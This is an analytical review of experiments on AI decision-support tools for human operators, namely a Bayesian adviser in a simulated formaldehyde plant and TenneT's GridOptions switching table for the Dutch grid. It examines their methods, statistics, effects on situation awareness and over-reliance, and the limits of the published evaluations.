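*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with the same plant and faults. Its 92 participants, in four groups, received 30 to 45 minutes of training and then dealt with the faults in the order above, spending 15 to 18 minutes on each. A third analysis, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), reports 47 participants but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

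These papers look like overlapping analyses of one experiment, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The group sizes in the papers by Mietkiewicz and Abbas match, and the workload table in Mietkiewicz's paper labels its groups G3 and G4, the names of the last two groups in the larger experiment.

### How the adviser chooses an action

The core of the adviser is a dynamic influence diagram. An influence diagram is a network of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones it affects and a table of probabilities for each effect. Some variables are decisions, and others are costs. A dynamic diagram repeats the network for successive moments, in this case ten one-minute steps.

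The software first checks whether the live data fit together. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measure the conflict between readings $\varepsilon_1,\ldots,\varepsilon_n$ as

$$\operatorname{conf}(\varepsilon)=\log\frac{P(\varepsilon_1)\,P(\varepsilon_2)\cdots P(\varepsilon_n)}{P(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\ldots,\varepsilon_n)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the readings would occur together if they were independent. The denominator is the probability the model assigns to their occurring together. A result above zero indicates a conflict.

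As an invented example, suppose the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 9% of the time. But automatic mode normally keeps the flow up, so the model gives the combination a probability of only 0.5%. The ratio of 9% to 0.5% is 18, and its base-10 logarithm is about 1.3.

The software then tests faults that could explain the conflict. Suppose the controller has failed 0.5% of the time, and a failure always causes a low flow. Automatic mode, a low flow and a failed controller would coincide 0.045% of the time if they were unrelated, but in the model they coincide 0.45% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.1 and its logarithm to −1. A failed controller therefore explains the conflict, and the software reports it.

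Unlike the solvent tank's model, the formaldehyde adviser receives the nitrogen flow as a reading and has states for several faults. But it can only identify faults that its designers have listed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found it infeasible to model the entire plant, so they modelled the tank for the first two faults and built a smaller model for the third. The experiment tested the adviser only on faults it was built for.

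Once it has a fault, the diagram predicts the effect of each action. For the tank, the prediction uses the ideal gas law:

$$P=\frac{m\,R\,T}{M\,V}$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $m$ the mass of nitrogen in the tank, $V$ the volume of the gas above the liquid, $T$ the temperature, $M$ the molar mass of nitrogen and $R$ the gas constant. At 298 kelvin, 1.15 kilograms of nitrogen per cubic metre gives a pressure of about 101,760 pascals, which is within the model's safe range of 101,200 to 102,600. If pumping enlarges the gas space by 1% and no nitrogen comes in, the pressure drops to about 100,750, which is below the range.

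The diagram uses intervals instead of exact values. To fill in its tables, Mietkiewicz and colleagues took 25 sample values from each interval of mass and volume, calculated the pressures, and counted how many fell in each pressure interval. Each step's result is the starting point for the next, up to ten minutes ahead. The model assumes that the operator makes the right decision at each later step, so a forecast may be too favourable if the operator is slow.

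The software scores an action $a$ by its expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_j U(a,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid\varepsilon)$$

Each $h_j$ is a possible outcome, $P(h_j\mid\varepsilon)$ is its probability given the readings, and $U$ is its value, which is negative for a cost. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at roughly a million dollars. If one valve setting had a 2% risk of an explosion and another a 0.1% risk (again invented figures), their expected costs would be $20,000 and $1,000, and the software would recommend the second.

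Because of the intervals, the diagram's recommendation for a valve is a range. A second program, a reinforcement-learning agent, narrows this to a single figure. The agent was trained by trial and error in the simulator, where it loses points for every deviation of the process from its set points. The software uses the agent's figure only if it falls inside the diagram's range. Otherwise the operator sees the range.

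According to the diagram, the best response to the first fault was to switch off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The agent proposed 5.6, which was within that range, so that became the advice. If it had proposed 7.5, the screen would have shown "4 to 7".

Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the diagram priority because people can inspect its equations, whereas the agent is a black box. The check helps when the agent produces an odd figure, but it offers no protection if the diagram is wrong. It could even discard a correct figure for falling outside the diagram's incorrect range.

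### What reached the screen

The participant saw a short recommended procedure, the fault the software had detected, and the potential consequences of that fault. In the nitrogen example, the message was essentially that the controller had failed and the participant should switch to manual and set the flow to 5.6. The software left out any action whose best setting was the normal one, so the recommended procedure was shorter than the written one.

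Participants couldn't see the model's scores and forecasts for the rejected actions, so they couldn't tell what would happen to the pressure at 3 cubic metres an hour, or whether slowing the pump would have worked nearly as well. A participant who read that the controller had failed could check that diagnosis by looking at whether the nitrogen flow was really low, but had no comparable way to check the choice of remedy.

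Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a "What If" display to show the consequences of following the advice, and point out that the diagram could supply the predictions. Showing the rejected options next to the recommended one, as GridOptions does for grid operators, would go further than their proposal.

### Earlier action, with less difference at the end

The experiment recorded two times for each fault. Reaction time ended when the participant took the first control action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual. Response time ended when the participant made the decisive adjustment, such as setting the correct flow. Each group's averages come from 21 people.

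| Fault | Time measured | Without the adviser | With the adviser | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | Reaction | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Pressure controller | Response | 339 seconds | 259 seconds | No |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | Response | 361 seconds | 155 seconds | Yes |
| Temperature controller | Reaction | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |
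| Temperature controller | Response | 788 seconds | 680 seconds | No |

The adviser clearly got people started sooner on the first two faults, but the head start lasted until the end only with the failed nitrogen supply. With the failed pressure controller, those who had the adviser began almost three minutes earlier on average but reached the correct setting only 80 seconds earlier. They took about two and a half minutes to get from their first action to the correct setting, compared with about one minute in the other group.

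Reaction times also varied widely. For the nitrogen supply, the standard deviation of the reaction time with the adviser was 84 seconds, larger than the average of 63. Since no time can be below zero, most people must have been quicker than the average and a few much slower. The slow ones may not have seen the advice. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants in the experiment didn't notice a suggestion immediately.

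Some of the head start probably came from the warning rather than the advice. According to Abbas and colleagues, the suggestion box could show the cause of a developing failure before any alarm sounded. The written procedures were organized by alarm, so people without the adviser had little to look up until an alarm went off. A third group with an early warning but no recommendation would have separated the two effects. A predicted trend showing the pressure heading for its limit might have produced much of the same gain.

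Earlier action did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas and colleagues recorded whether each run ended in a safe state, with air in the tank, with a plant shutdown or with an overheated reactor. Averaged over the scenarios, the consequences were nearly the same in both groups, but the group with the adviser had fewer alarms and followed the prescribed control actions more accurately.

With the failed temperature controller, none of the differences was significant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues think people's behaviour varied too much in such a complex task. Simulations by Abbas and colleagues suggest another reason. To keep the reactor temperature steady, the agent has to change the cooling constantly and abruptly, in a wave-like pattern. A program can do this, but a person also handling a flood of alarms has trouble copying each new figure in time. Abbas and colleagues conclude that such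 a task might suit full automation, once the operator has agreed to it. They add that the agent would need to allow for human delays when advising people.

### Less frustration, but the same workload

After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Only frustration differed significantly between the groups, and it was lower with the adviser. Mietkiewicz and colleagues claim in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but their table shows no significant difference in the overall index or in mental demand, the item closest to that claim.

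Even the result on frustration is fairly weak. It is one of seven comparisons, with a p-value of 0.02 or 0.04 depending on the test. If the adviser made no difference and the seven comparisons were independent, at least one would reach 0.02 by chance about 13% of the time. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also cite a lower heart rate as a sign of reduced workload. That comparison used smartwatch data from 14 people in one group and 17 in the other, and was borderline significant.

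Two of the paper's authors worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software runs the influence diagram. This is a reason to rely more on the paper's tables than on its abstract, though it doesn't invalidate the measurements.

### Measuring situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness with a questionnaire after each scenario and with live questions during it. The questionnaire, the situation awareness rating technique (SART), asks people to rate ten aspects of what they have just been through. These form three groups: the demands of the situation, such as its complexity and instability; the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare capacity; and understanding, which covers the amount and quality of information and how familiar the situation was. The score is

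$$\text{SART}=U-(D-S)$$

where $U$ is understanding, $D$ demand and $S$ supply. Someone with 15 points for understanding, 12 for demand and 16 for supply scores 19. If the same person concentrates harder and supply goes up to 18, the score becomes 21, although the person may know nothing more about the plant.

The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the ten ratings. The adviser may have had no effect on awareness, or people may be unable to tell how much they have missed, because they can't take into account readings they never looked at.

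The live questions come from the situation present assessment method (SPAM), in which a researcher questions participants while the simulation keeps running. The researchers asked three questions per scenario and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The group with the adviser scored significantly lower overall. It scored lower on monitoring and intervention, but planning scores did not differ significantly.

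However, Amazu and colleagues' list of questions shows that the two groups didn't get the same test. In the first two scenarios, people without the adviser had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, and later why the low-pressure alarm had gone off and what they intended to do. People with the adviser had to say what the decision-support system was about, and later what it had suggested and whether that was clear. Only the last question, about what would change in the system after they had acted and why, was the same for both groups.

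The timing of the questions also differed. In *Experiment data*, a description of the data set, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that most participants heard the questions at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but those with the adviser heard them right after specific actions. The scorers could probably also tell the groups apart, because half the answers were about a suggestion.

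This makes the lower monitoring score hard to interpret, because it seems to compare answers to different questions. The intervention score is better evidence. If the scores follow the order of the questions, the intervention score comes from the shared question about what will change. In that case, people who had followed a recommendation were worse at saying what their action would do to the plant. Anticipating what comes next is the third level of awareness. The adviser had calculated the effects of the action but didn't show them. A forecast next to the advice might have raised people's scores, though not necessarily their understanding.

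Abbas and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the adviser affected situation awareness. In the abstract and conclusion they report an increase, but in the introduction they warn that awareness may decrease. The group with the adviser scored lower on both measures, which supports the warning, and the discussion also describes awareness as lower. The claim of an increase may come from comparisons among the people who had the adviser, where those who followed it more closely tended to score higher on the live questions. Those comparisons can't show whether having an adviser helps. Two of the questions were also about the adviser's suggestions, so people who had read the suggestions carefully could answer more easily, which partly explains the link.

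### How people used the advice

Amazu and colleagues observed that participants with the adviser could still use the written procedures, and many preferred them. Some turned to the adviser only when they realised they didn't have time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both. The two sources often gave the same guidance in different forms, and participants sometimes thought they conflicted. Those who did tended to stop using the adviser.

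Eye-tracking glasses recorded similar differences. Heat maps by Abbas and colleagues show that the group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, but one person looked almost only at the procedures and another only at the recommended actions. A few used the agent's exact figures as well, or checked the advice against a procedure.

Abbas and colleagues compared six of these people in pairs. In one pair, the participant who relied on written procedures took longer to act and ended with worse consequences than the one who used the adviser, but gave the adviser a higher trust rating. This participant had the most industry experience of the six. Abbas and colleagues suggest that, in hindsight, the participant thought following the adviser would have gone better. In another pair, the person who followed the recommended actions but paid less attention to the exact figures performed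 better, while the one who used both had better situation awareness. These comparisons illustrate what can happen, but they can't support a general rule because each involves only two people.

The four-group study adds ratings of how helpful people found each tool. The first group had paper procedures and alarms that all looked alike. The second had the same procedures but colour-coded alarms, the third had the procedures on a screen, and the fourth also had the adviser. Colour-coding made the clearest difference. For the first fault, the average rating for help with alarm priorities was 2.81 without colours and 4.38 with them. Adding the adviser made no significant difference to how people rated the procedures. For the failed nitrogen supply, people with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated their procedures significantly higher than those with the adviser did, at 4.57 against 3.98.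 These ratings are opinions, so they don't establish which group ran the plant better.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to forecast what the operator would do. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from a series of observations. The observations were plant readings, alarms and actions such as opening a procedure or using a manual switch. The model sorted each second of a run into one of three states. They compared these states with the records and found that one appeared for participants who failed the temperature scenario and never for those who succeeded. They report 95.8% accuracy and say the model often signalled a failure well in advance. They propose using it to warn the operator or supervisor, or to offer to take over a task. They leave testing how well it would work on new people to a later study.

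### Over-reliance or efficient attention

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance could explain the lower awareness scores. People who work through a written procedure take longer, but they have to look at the plant and come to understand the problem, which people can skip when they receive a finished answer. The weaker answers to questions about what an action would change fit this explanation.

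A more favourable reading is that participants with the adviser used their attention well. They opened fewer close-up drawings of the plant and made smaller, slower eye movements, which is sensible if the adviser has already found the fault and they can concentrate on the valve. A good operator doesn't need to know everything about a plant, and a lower score on a general question matters little if the pressure is back to normal.

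The experiment can't show which of these readings is right, because in these scenarios someone who followed every suggestion without thinking would have done well. To find out whether the missing knowledge matters, researchers would have to create a situation in which people need it, for instance by switching off the adviser halfway through a fault or having it keep giving a wrong diagnosis.

The published accounts of the experiment describe no such condition. Abbas and colleagues treat the agent's advice as optimal and count any departure from it as human error, so a participant who rightly overruled the agent would have received a lower score.

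The adviser's errors were temporary. When the nitrogen supply failed, the diagram first identified the controller as the cause, as in the previous scenario. Ten seconds later it checked again, found that the conflict remained, and switched to the correct fault. When the temperature controller failed, the adviser first recommended a manual adjustment that couldn't work, then told the participant to call the supervisor. In both cases, the participant only had to keep following the suggestions. These scenarios therefore don't show how people behave when an aid stays wrong, which requires experiments with deliberately faulty aids.

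### What students and short scenarios can establish

The participants in the larger experiment were 25 years old on average, and most were studying for a master's degree in chemical engineering. They knew the chemistry but had little experience of control rooms, and they had learned this plant in under an hour. There is reasonably good evidence that an adviser leads people like them to act earlier on familiar types of fault. The finding might apply to trainees and new operators, the users Abbas and colleagues have in mind.

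Experienced operators might save less time, because they already know which valve to adjust when the pressure drops. They might also lose less awareness, because a good mental model of the plant doesn't disappear when the AI makes a suggestion. Or the loss might take years to appear. Marot and colleagues worried that grid operators would gradually lose expertise, and three 15-minute runs are too short to show that.

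Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend keeping the adviser for when time is too short for the written procedures, and encouraging operators to use the procedures otherwise. This would keep operators in practice with the procedures, and some participants already worked this way without being told to. But the adviser made no significant difference in the scenario with the most alarms and the heaviest demands. For the advice to help in a real emergency, designers will have to test it under such demands, with figures that change slowly enough for a busy operator to follow.

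## A table of forecast outcomes in the Dutch grid control room

At TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, senior operators can plan the coming day using a table that forecasts the outcomes of different options. A tool called GridOptions produces the table and shows several plans side by side, unlike the adviser in the formaldehyde plant. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain how TenneT built the tool with the French company Artelys and Delft University of Technology, and report on its first deployment.

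### Congestion, switching and N-1 analysis

A line or transformer is congested when the power flowing through it approaches or exceeds what it can safely carry. TenneT built GridOptions for a part of its 110-kilovolt grid where land is fairly cheap and developers want to connect many solar parks. The parks have changed how power flows there, so operators have to intervene more often. Across the country, congestion has forced TenneT to refuse new connections in a growing number of regions and to postpone maintenance. TenneT also spends more on redispatch, which means paying producers to change their output.

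Switching is much cheaper. In a substation, lines connect to thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars into one electrical junction. Opening the coupler splits the junction in two. Power divides among the available routes according to their impedance, which is how strongly they oppose alternating current, so a split can move power from a heavily loaded line to a less loaded one.

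Operators also have to check whether the grid would stay within its limits if any single element failed. This is called an N-1 analysis, and an N-0 analysis is the same calculation with everything in service. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written with TenneT, explains that if two identical lines run side by side, each can normally carry only half its capacity, because it may have to take over the other's load. Operators sometimes accept an N-1 load of 100 to 120% for a while, which means using 50 to 60% of each line's physical capacity, knowing that an overload will follow if the wrong element fails in that time.

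An invented substation shows how switching and N-1 analysis work together. It receives 40 megawatts (MW) from one solar park and 80 MW from another. Two old lines with a limit of 50 MW each and two new lines with a limit of 100 MW each carry the power away. The old lines have half the impedance of the new ones, so each carries twice as much power. With the coupler closed, each old line carries 40 MW and each new line 20 MW, so no line is overloaded. But if one old line fails, its power spreads over the other three, and the remaining old line carries 60 MW, or 120% of its limit.

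Opening the coupler puts the first park on the old lines and the second on the new ones. Each old line then carries 20 MW, or 40 MW if the other fails. Each new line carries 40 MW, or 80 MW if the other fails. The highest N-1 load drops from 120% to 80%, and neither park has to produce less. But each park then has only two routes to the rest of the grid instead of four. TenneT's operators prefer to leave all couplers closed when the grid allows it.

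### From a million configurations to thirty plans

The number of possible configurations grows very quickly with the number of substations. GridOptions limits the number by allowing at most three open couplers at a time and requiring at least two lines or transformers on each busbar. Even so, if each of the nine substations had six lines, there would be 25 ways to divide the lines at each substation between two busbars, and about 1.3 million permitted configurations overall. The software has to test each configuration for every hour of the day and for every element that might fail.

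To do this fast enough, it starts with an approximation. The DC load flow treats the grid somewhat like a direct-current circuit and ignores losses and differences in voltage. This makes the equations linear, so the software doesn't have to solve the whole grid again for each failure. The flow on line $l$ after line $k$ fails is simply

$$f_l' = f_l + d_{lk}\,f_k$$

where $f_l$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the failure and $d_{lk}$ is the share of the failed line's power that moves to line $l$. In the invented substation, half of the failed line's 40 MW moves to the other old line, which gives 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 MW. The shares depend on the connections and impedances but not on the weather, so the software can use the same ones for every hour. Similar factors give the effect of splitting a busbar. The software also discards any configuration in which a single failure would cut off part of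 the grid.

The next step, which Viebahn and colleagues call Tetris selection, keeps the configurations that stay safe longest. Suppose configuration A stays within its limits from midnight to 11:00, B from 10:00 to 17:00, C from 12:00 to 15:00, and D from 16:00 to midnight. If the algorithm needed only one configuration for each hour, it would take A first because it lasts longest, then add B and D to cover the remaining hours. It would drop C, even if C put the least load on the lines in the early afternoon. The real algorithm requires more than one configuration for each hour, but it also favors those that operators can leave in place longer.

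The software then combines the remaining configurations into strategies. A strategy specifies a configuration for each hour of the day, and a good one does well on five objectives:

- a low load on the lines with everything in service (N-0);
- a low load after any single failure (N-1);
- few moments in the day at which operators have to switch;
- few open couplers;
- few changes between one configuration and the next.

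These objectives conflict, so the software turns them into a single cost and looks for the cheapest route through the day:

$$\text{cost}=\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,c_i(s_{t-1},s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the configuration in hour $t$, $c_i$ is the penalty under objective $i$ for moving to that configuration or staying in it, and $w_i$ is the weight of that objective. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, finds the series of configurations with the lowest total.

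The result depends on the weights. Over three hours on a duller day at the invented substation, the highest N-1 loads with the coupler closed are 90%, 99% and 96%, which add up to 2.85. With the coupler open from the start, they are 60%, 66% and 64%, which add up to 1.90, but the operator has to switch once. If only load and the number of switching actions count, the strategy with the lower weighted total is better. With a weight of 0.4 for load and 0.6 for switching, the total is 1.14 for leaving the coupler closed and 1.36 for opening it, so leaving it closed is better. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 2.28 and 1.72, so opening it is better. GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and keeps several of the best strategies for each, so nobody has to decide in advance how much weight to give a switching action. It also adds every configuration that could stay in place all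 day.

This still produces too many strategies for an operator to read. The software groups them by the substations they use. From each group, it keeps the best strategy for each objective, the one with the best average, and a few with the fewest switching moments. There are usually four or five groups, which leaves 20 to 30 strategies. Without grouping, the thirty strategies with the best scores might all be small variations on one idea, and all would be useless on a day when technicians were working at the substation they had in common.

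Finally, PowerFactory, the commercial program TenneT already uses for planning, runs a full load-flow calculation for the selected strategies. The operator therefore sees figures from a familiar program instead of the approximation. The full calculation can show that a strategy is worse than it looked in the approximation, but it can't recover a good strategy that an earlier step discarded by mistake.

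None of these steps uses machine learning, although Viebahn and colleagues describe GridOptions as AI. They mention machine learning only as a way to make later versions faster.

### The same options every evening

In its first deployment, GridOptions used a fixed shortlist of strategies and recalculated their results every evening with the next day's forecasts. The full search ran separately on a large set of past days. The developers planned to use its results to update the shortlist, perhaps once a month, after discussing new strategies with the operators.

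One reason was computing time. Operators analyse the grid the evening before and could wait about an hour for an answer, but the full search could take longer than that. The other reason was that operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it on a real grid, and thirty new ones every evening would have been too many.

The shortlist therefore gives operators time to learn what each option does, including how it behaves when the forecast is slightly wrong. That knowledge is hard to get from a table. But an unusual day may need a strategy that isn't on the list, and the operator can't tell from the screen whether the full search would have found one. GridOptions can therefore leave out an option that its own search would find, whereas the table at the solvent tank left out options because nobody had thought of them.

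### Reading the table

The main screen shows each strategy hour by hour. For every hour, it gives the highest N-1 load, the highest N-0 load, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. For the invented substation on a sunny day, part of such a table could look like this:

| Strategy | Value shown | 09:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 | 15:00 | 17:00 |
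|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All couplers closed | Highest N-1 load | 90% | 105% | 120% | 105% | 90% |
| | Highest N-0 load | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| | Substations to switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Open couplers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open one coupler at 11:00 | Highest N-1 load | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| | Highest N-0 load | 60% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| | Substations to switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
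| | Open couplers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first strategy is to do nothing, which GridOptions uses as the default. An operator can see from the table that the problem lasts from late morning to mid-afternoon, that it would occur only after a failure, and that one switching action removes it. The table also shows the drawback of that action, which is that a coupler stays open for the rest of the day.

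The operator can sort and filter the strategies, open a list of the loads on individual lines, and look at drawings of the substations with the changed switches. The interface also has to show which switches cannot be operated remotely. This affects the choice, because a strategy that looks simple in the table may require someone to drive to a substation.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three operators while they carried out tasks with GridOptions. They found a pattern of 20 steps:

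- *Steps 1 to 4.* The operator decides to analyse the next day, opens the tool, and chooses the day and the version of the data.
- *Steps 5 to 10.* The operator looks at the default strategy, finds the congested hours, and opens a detailed table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.
- *Steps 11 to 14.* The operator decides that a remedy is necessary, adds other strategies to the main table, compares them and picks the best.
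- *Steps 15 to 18.* The operator opens the detailed table for that strategy and checks the individual lines.
- *Steps 19 and 20.* The operator opens the drawing of the substation and reads off the exact switching actions.

The operators examined the problem before they saw any remedies, which gave them a chance to form their own view of it. They also chose a strategy before they looked at its details. This spared them from reading thirty detailed tables, but it meant that they were checking a strategy they already favoured. Rouse found that people look for evidence that confirms their guess, which suggests that operators checking in this order are less likely to notice faults.

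The detailed table can show that a line remains close to its limit, but its figures come from the same model and forecast as those in the main table. If the forecast for a solar park is wrong, both tables will contain the error. The operator chooses which version of the forecast to use, but none of the 20 steps compares the forecast with another source.

Viebahn and colleagues calculated two scores from the recordings. The operators scored 100 out of 100 for how closely they followed the expected pattern and 99.3 for how much they resembled one another. They differed only when some skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. These scores suggest that the screens are clear, but they don't measure the quality of the decisions. An operator who chose a bad strategy in the same 20 steps would score just as well.

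### The benefits in use at TenneT

Viebahn and colleagues' account of the first deployment reports that fairly simple strategies can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. If this is a proportion of the load, a line at 115% of its limit would end up between 92% and about 104%, so these strategies would not remove every overload. On one example day, switching two substations in the morning was enough to relieve several congested hours. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often considered, but don't show the comparison. They leave a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

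These benefits are reductions in load that the full load-flow program predicts from the next day's forecast. Finding the actual reduction would require repeating the calculation with measurements taken on the day, which Viebahn and colleagues plan to do because the forecasts usually contain errors. The operator also chooses from a list of options, and the option with the best of many imperfect forecasts tends to turn out worse than predicted.

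The results still matter because the switches already exist, operators had not been using many of the possible configurations, and each overload that switching prevents may save a payment to a producer. The calculation also has a sound physical basis, since engineers know the impedances of their lines much more accurately than they can predict the next day's sunshine. The forecasts are therefore probably more reliable about how a given amount of power will divide among the lines than about how much power there will be.

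### Evidence for and against each option

GridOptions is based on an approach called evaluative AI, which Koster traces to a 2023 paper by Miller. Miller criticized decision aids that make a recommendation and then explain it, arguing that people often ignore the explanations or trust them blindly. He wanted aids to help people test their own hypotheses instead.

In the invented table, the drop in N-1 load favors opening the coupler, and the extra switching and the open coupler itself count against it. GridOptions doesn't combine these into a verdict. An operator who expects a thunderstorm may care most about the grid surviving a failure, while one on an understaffed shift may prefer the strategy with the least switching.

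This is the basis of the designers' claim about over-reliance and under-reliance. Operators have no single answer to accept, so they have to compare the strategies, and an operator who dislikes one can choose another instead of rejecting the tool. The designers had reason to worry about rejection, because TenneT's operators were used to software that found problems but didn't propose solutions. Koster also cites work by Marot as showing that operators engage better with an AI that compares strategies than with one that gives a single answer.

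But operators who engage with the table may still not notice errors in it. Suppose that at the invented substation, the first solar park produces 60 MW instead of the forecast 40, and clouds reduce the second from 80 MW to 20. With the coupler closed, the highest N-1 load would be 80%. With it open, the first park's 60 MW would have to leave through the two old lines, and if one failed, the other would carry 120% of its limit. The table had forecast the reverse, 120% with the coupler closed and 80% with it open, so an operator who carefully weighed every objective could still choose the worse strategy.

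Comparing options helps when they differ in ways the operator can judge, such as the amount of switching, but it doesn't help the operator notice an error that all the forecasts share. That takes information from outside the table, such as a weather report or a call from the solar park. Comparison might make operators more alert to such information, because they have to think about why one strategy works better than another, but it might also take up the time they would have spent looking for it. An operator might instead sort the table by N-1 load and take the top row, and one who does that every evening is using GridOptions as a recommender.

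### What the 2025 evaluation measured

The evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues included all eight senior operators who used the tool. Each had a separate session in the control room, with a questionnaire about AI and 11 small tasks. Three of them later did broader tasks and filled in questionnaires on workload and usability. The researchers chose these three based on the first session, in which two had performed excellently and one less well.

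| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

Four of the eight operators completed every task without help. Two others had a question about the substation drawings, and the remaining two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The tasks tested whether operators could navigate the interface, and success meant taking the on-screen actions listed as correct for each task.

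The trust score comes from questions about confidence in AI decision-support tools, familiarity with them, and willingness to use this one daily. The operators had little experience with AI, were neutral about relying on it, disagreed about how much transparency they needed, and were positive about its potential. A score of 69.2 can't show whether they trusted GridOptions too much or too little without a measure of how often its forecasts were right.

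The usability score is high, though the three operators were less enthusiastic about how well the tool was integrated. The workload score is zero, the lowest possible, which may reflect a quiet test with well-designed screens, familiar strategies and skilled users. The researchers want to use these results as a baseline for later tools, but no later tool can improve on a workload of zero. Because only three people took part, two of them chosen for their skill, the scores are little evidence of how an average operator would find the tool on a difficult evening.

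No test included a situation in which the AI offered a less than ideal solution. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it for further research, along with tests under higher workload or stress. The claim about over-reliance remains untested here, because over-reliance can be detected only when there is a flaw in the AI's advice for operators to catch. Several of the paper's authors, including the first, worked for TenneT, so a test by outsiders would be especially useful.

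Such a test wouldn't have to endanger the grid. Researchers could give operators data from a past day when a producer's schedule was wrong and another system contained a clue to the error, then record who noticed the error. They could show half the operators the table and the other half only the recommended strategy. This would compare evaluative AI with the kind of aid it is meant to improve on, a comparison the 2025 evaluation didn't attempt.

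### An overload that the forecast missed

Koster saw a wrong schedule cause trouble while observing TenneT's control room during parts of two shifts. An operator noticed that the load on a line had risen to 110%, although the forecast showed no congestion there. He began to prepare a backup plan. When the load reached 120% and the alarms came on, he thought of two ways to reroute the power and tested each in the control room's simulation software, but neither relieved the line enough.

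Redispatch would have taken too long, so the operator tested a third option, isolating part of the grid. The simulation showed that this would remove the overload but leave the grid unable to survive some single failures. He accepted that risk for the time being, and then arranged for two producers to reduce their output as a lasting solution. He found out only afterwards that the cause was a producer that had declared an output of 0 MW but was delivering 70 MW.

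The tests he ran were option forecasts too, but he had to think of the options himself and try them one at a time. The tests started from the live state of the grid, so they included the undeclared 70 MW even though nobody knew where it came from. GridOptions takes its data from the planning forecast instead, so a table prepared the evening before would presumably have included the producer at 0 MW and shown no problem. An operator who relied on that table alone would have made an omission error. This operator was watching the live data and noticed the rising load before the alarm.

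Koster saw that forecasts came out only every one to three hours, so they were often out of date. They also didn't show what caused the congestion they predicted. When a forecast was wrong, operators had to search several systems to find out why, and the grid stayed at risk while they worked out a solution. Outdated grid data also makes N-1 analysis less reliable, as it did before the 2003 blackout in North America.

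In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on how often a wrong forecast turns a good switching plan into a harmful one. They tested a different kind of tool on a simulated grid with 118 substations. This software learned by trial and error which switching actions relieve congestion, and it can suggest actions to an operator in real time. They had it plan for one set of forecasts, then changed the wind power and compared its actions with doing nothing. Two of the four changes raised or lowered production at every wind farm by 10%. The other two raised production by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other.

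More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share did much worse than doing nothing, and some of these caused overloads that Fuxjäger and colleagues call potentially disastrous. A few such cases occurred even with the correct forecast, but many more occurred with the altered ones. The researchers admit that the four changes were arbitrary. The figures don't apply to the Dutch grid, but they show that the reversal at the invented substation can happen in a realistic network, and that software can check for it in advance by running each plan on several forecasts.

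In the same study, the operator can also choose by setting a preference between switching and redispatch, and the software produces a matching plan. On simulated days with congestion, a plan based only on switching left about 5% of the overload that would have occurred without action. A plan based only on redispatch left 0.7%. A plan that weighted the two equally left 0.4% and needed only about a fifth as much redispatch as the redispatch-only plan. An operator who compares such plans can see how much extra switching is needed to reduce redispatch.

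The main argument for using a trained system is that it can handle a grid too large for anyone to test every configuration. GridOptions covers nine substations, and its results are easier to explain. If an operator asks why a certain configuration isn't on the list, an engineer can look up which rule removed it, or whether another configuration lasted longer. With a trained system, the answer may only be that the software gave the configuration a low value. The company behind the study, enliteAI, develops this technology, which according to the study is still a long way from use in a real control room.

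### Less uncertainty, but less time

An operator who waits gets a better forecast but has less time to act on it. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) argue that a decision-support tool should therefore work differently a day ahead, within the day and in real time. Their work is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that develops AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote their framework for the same project.

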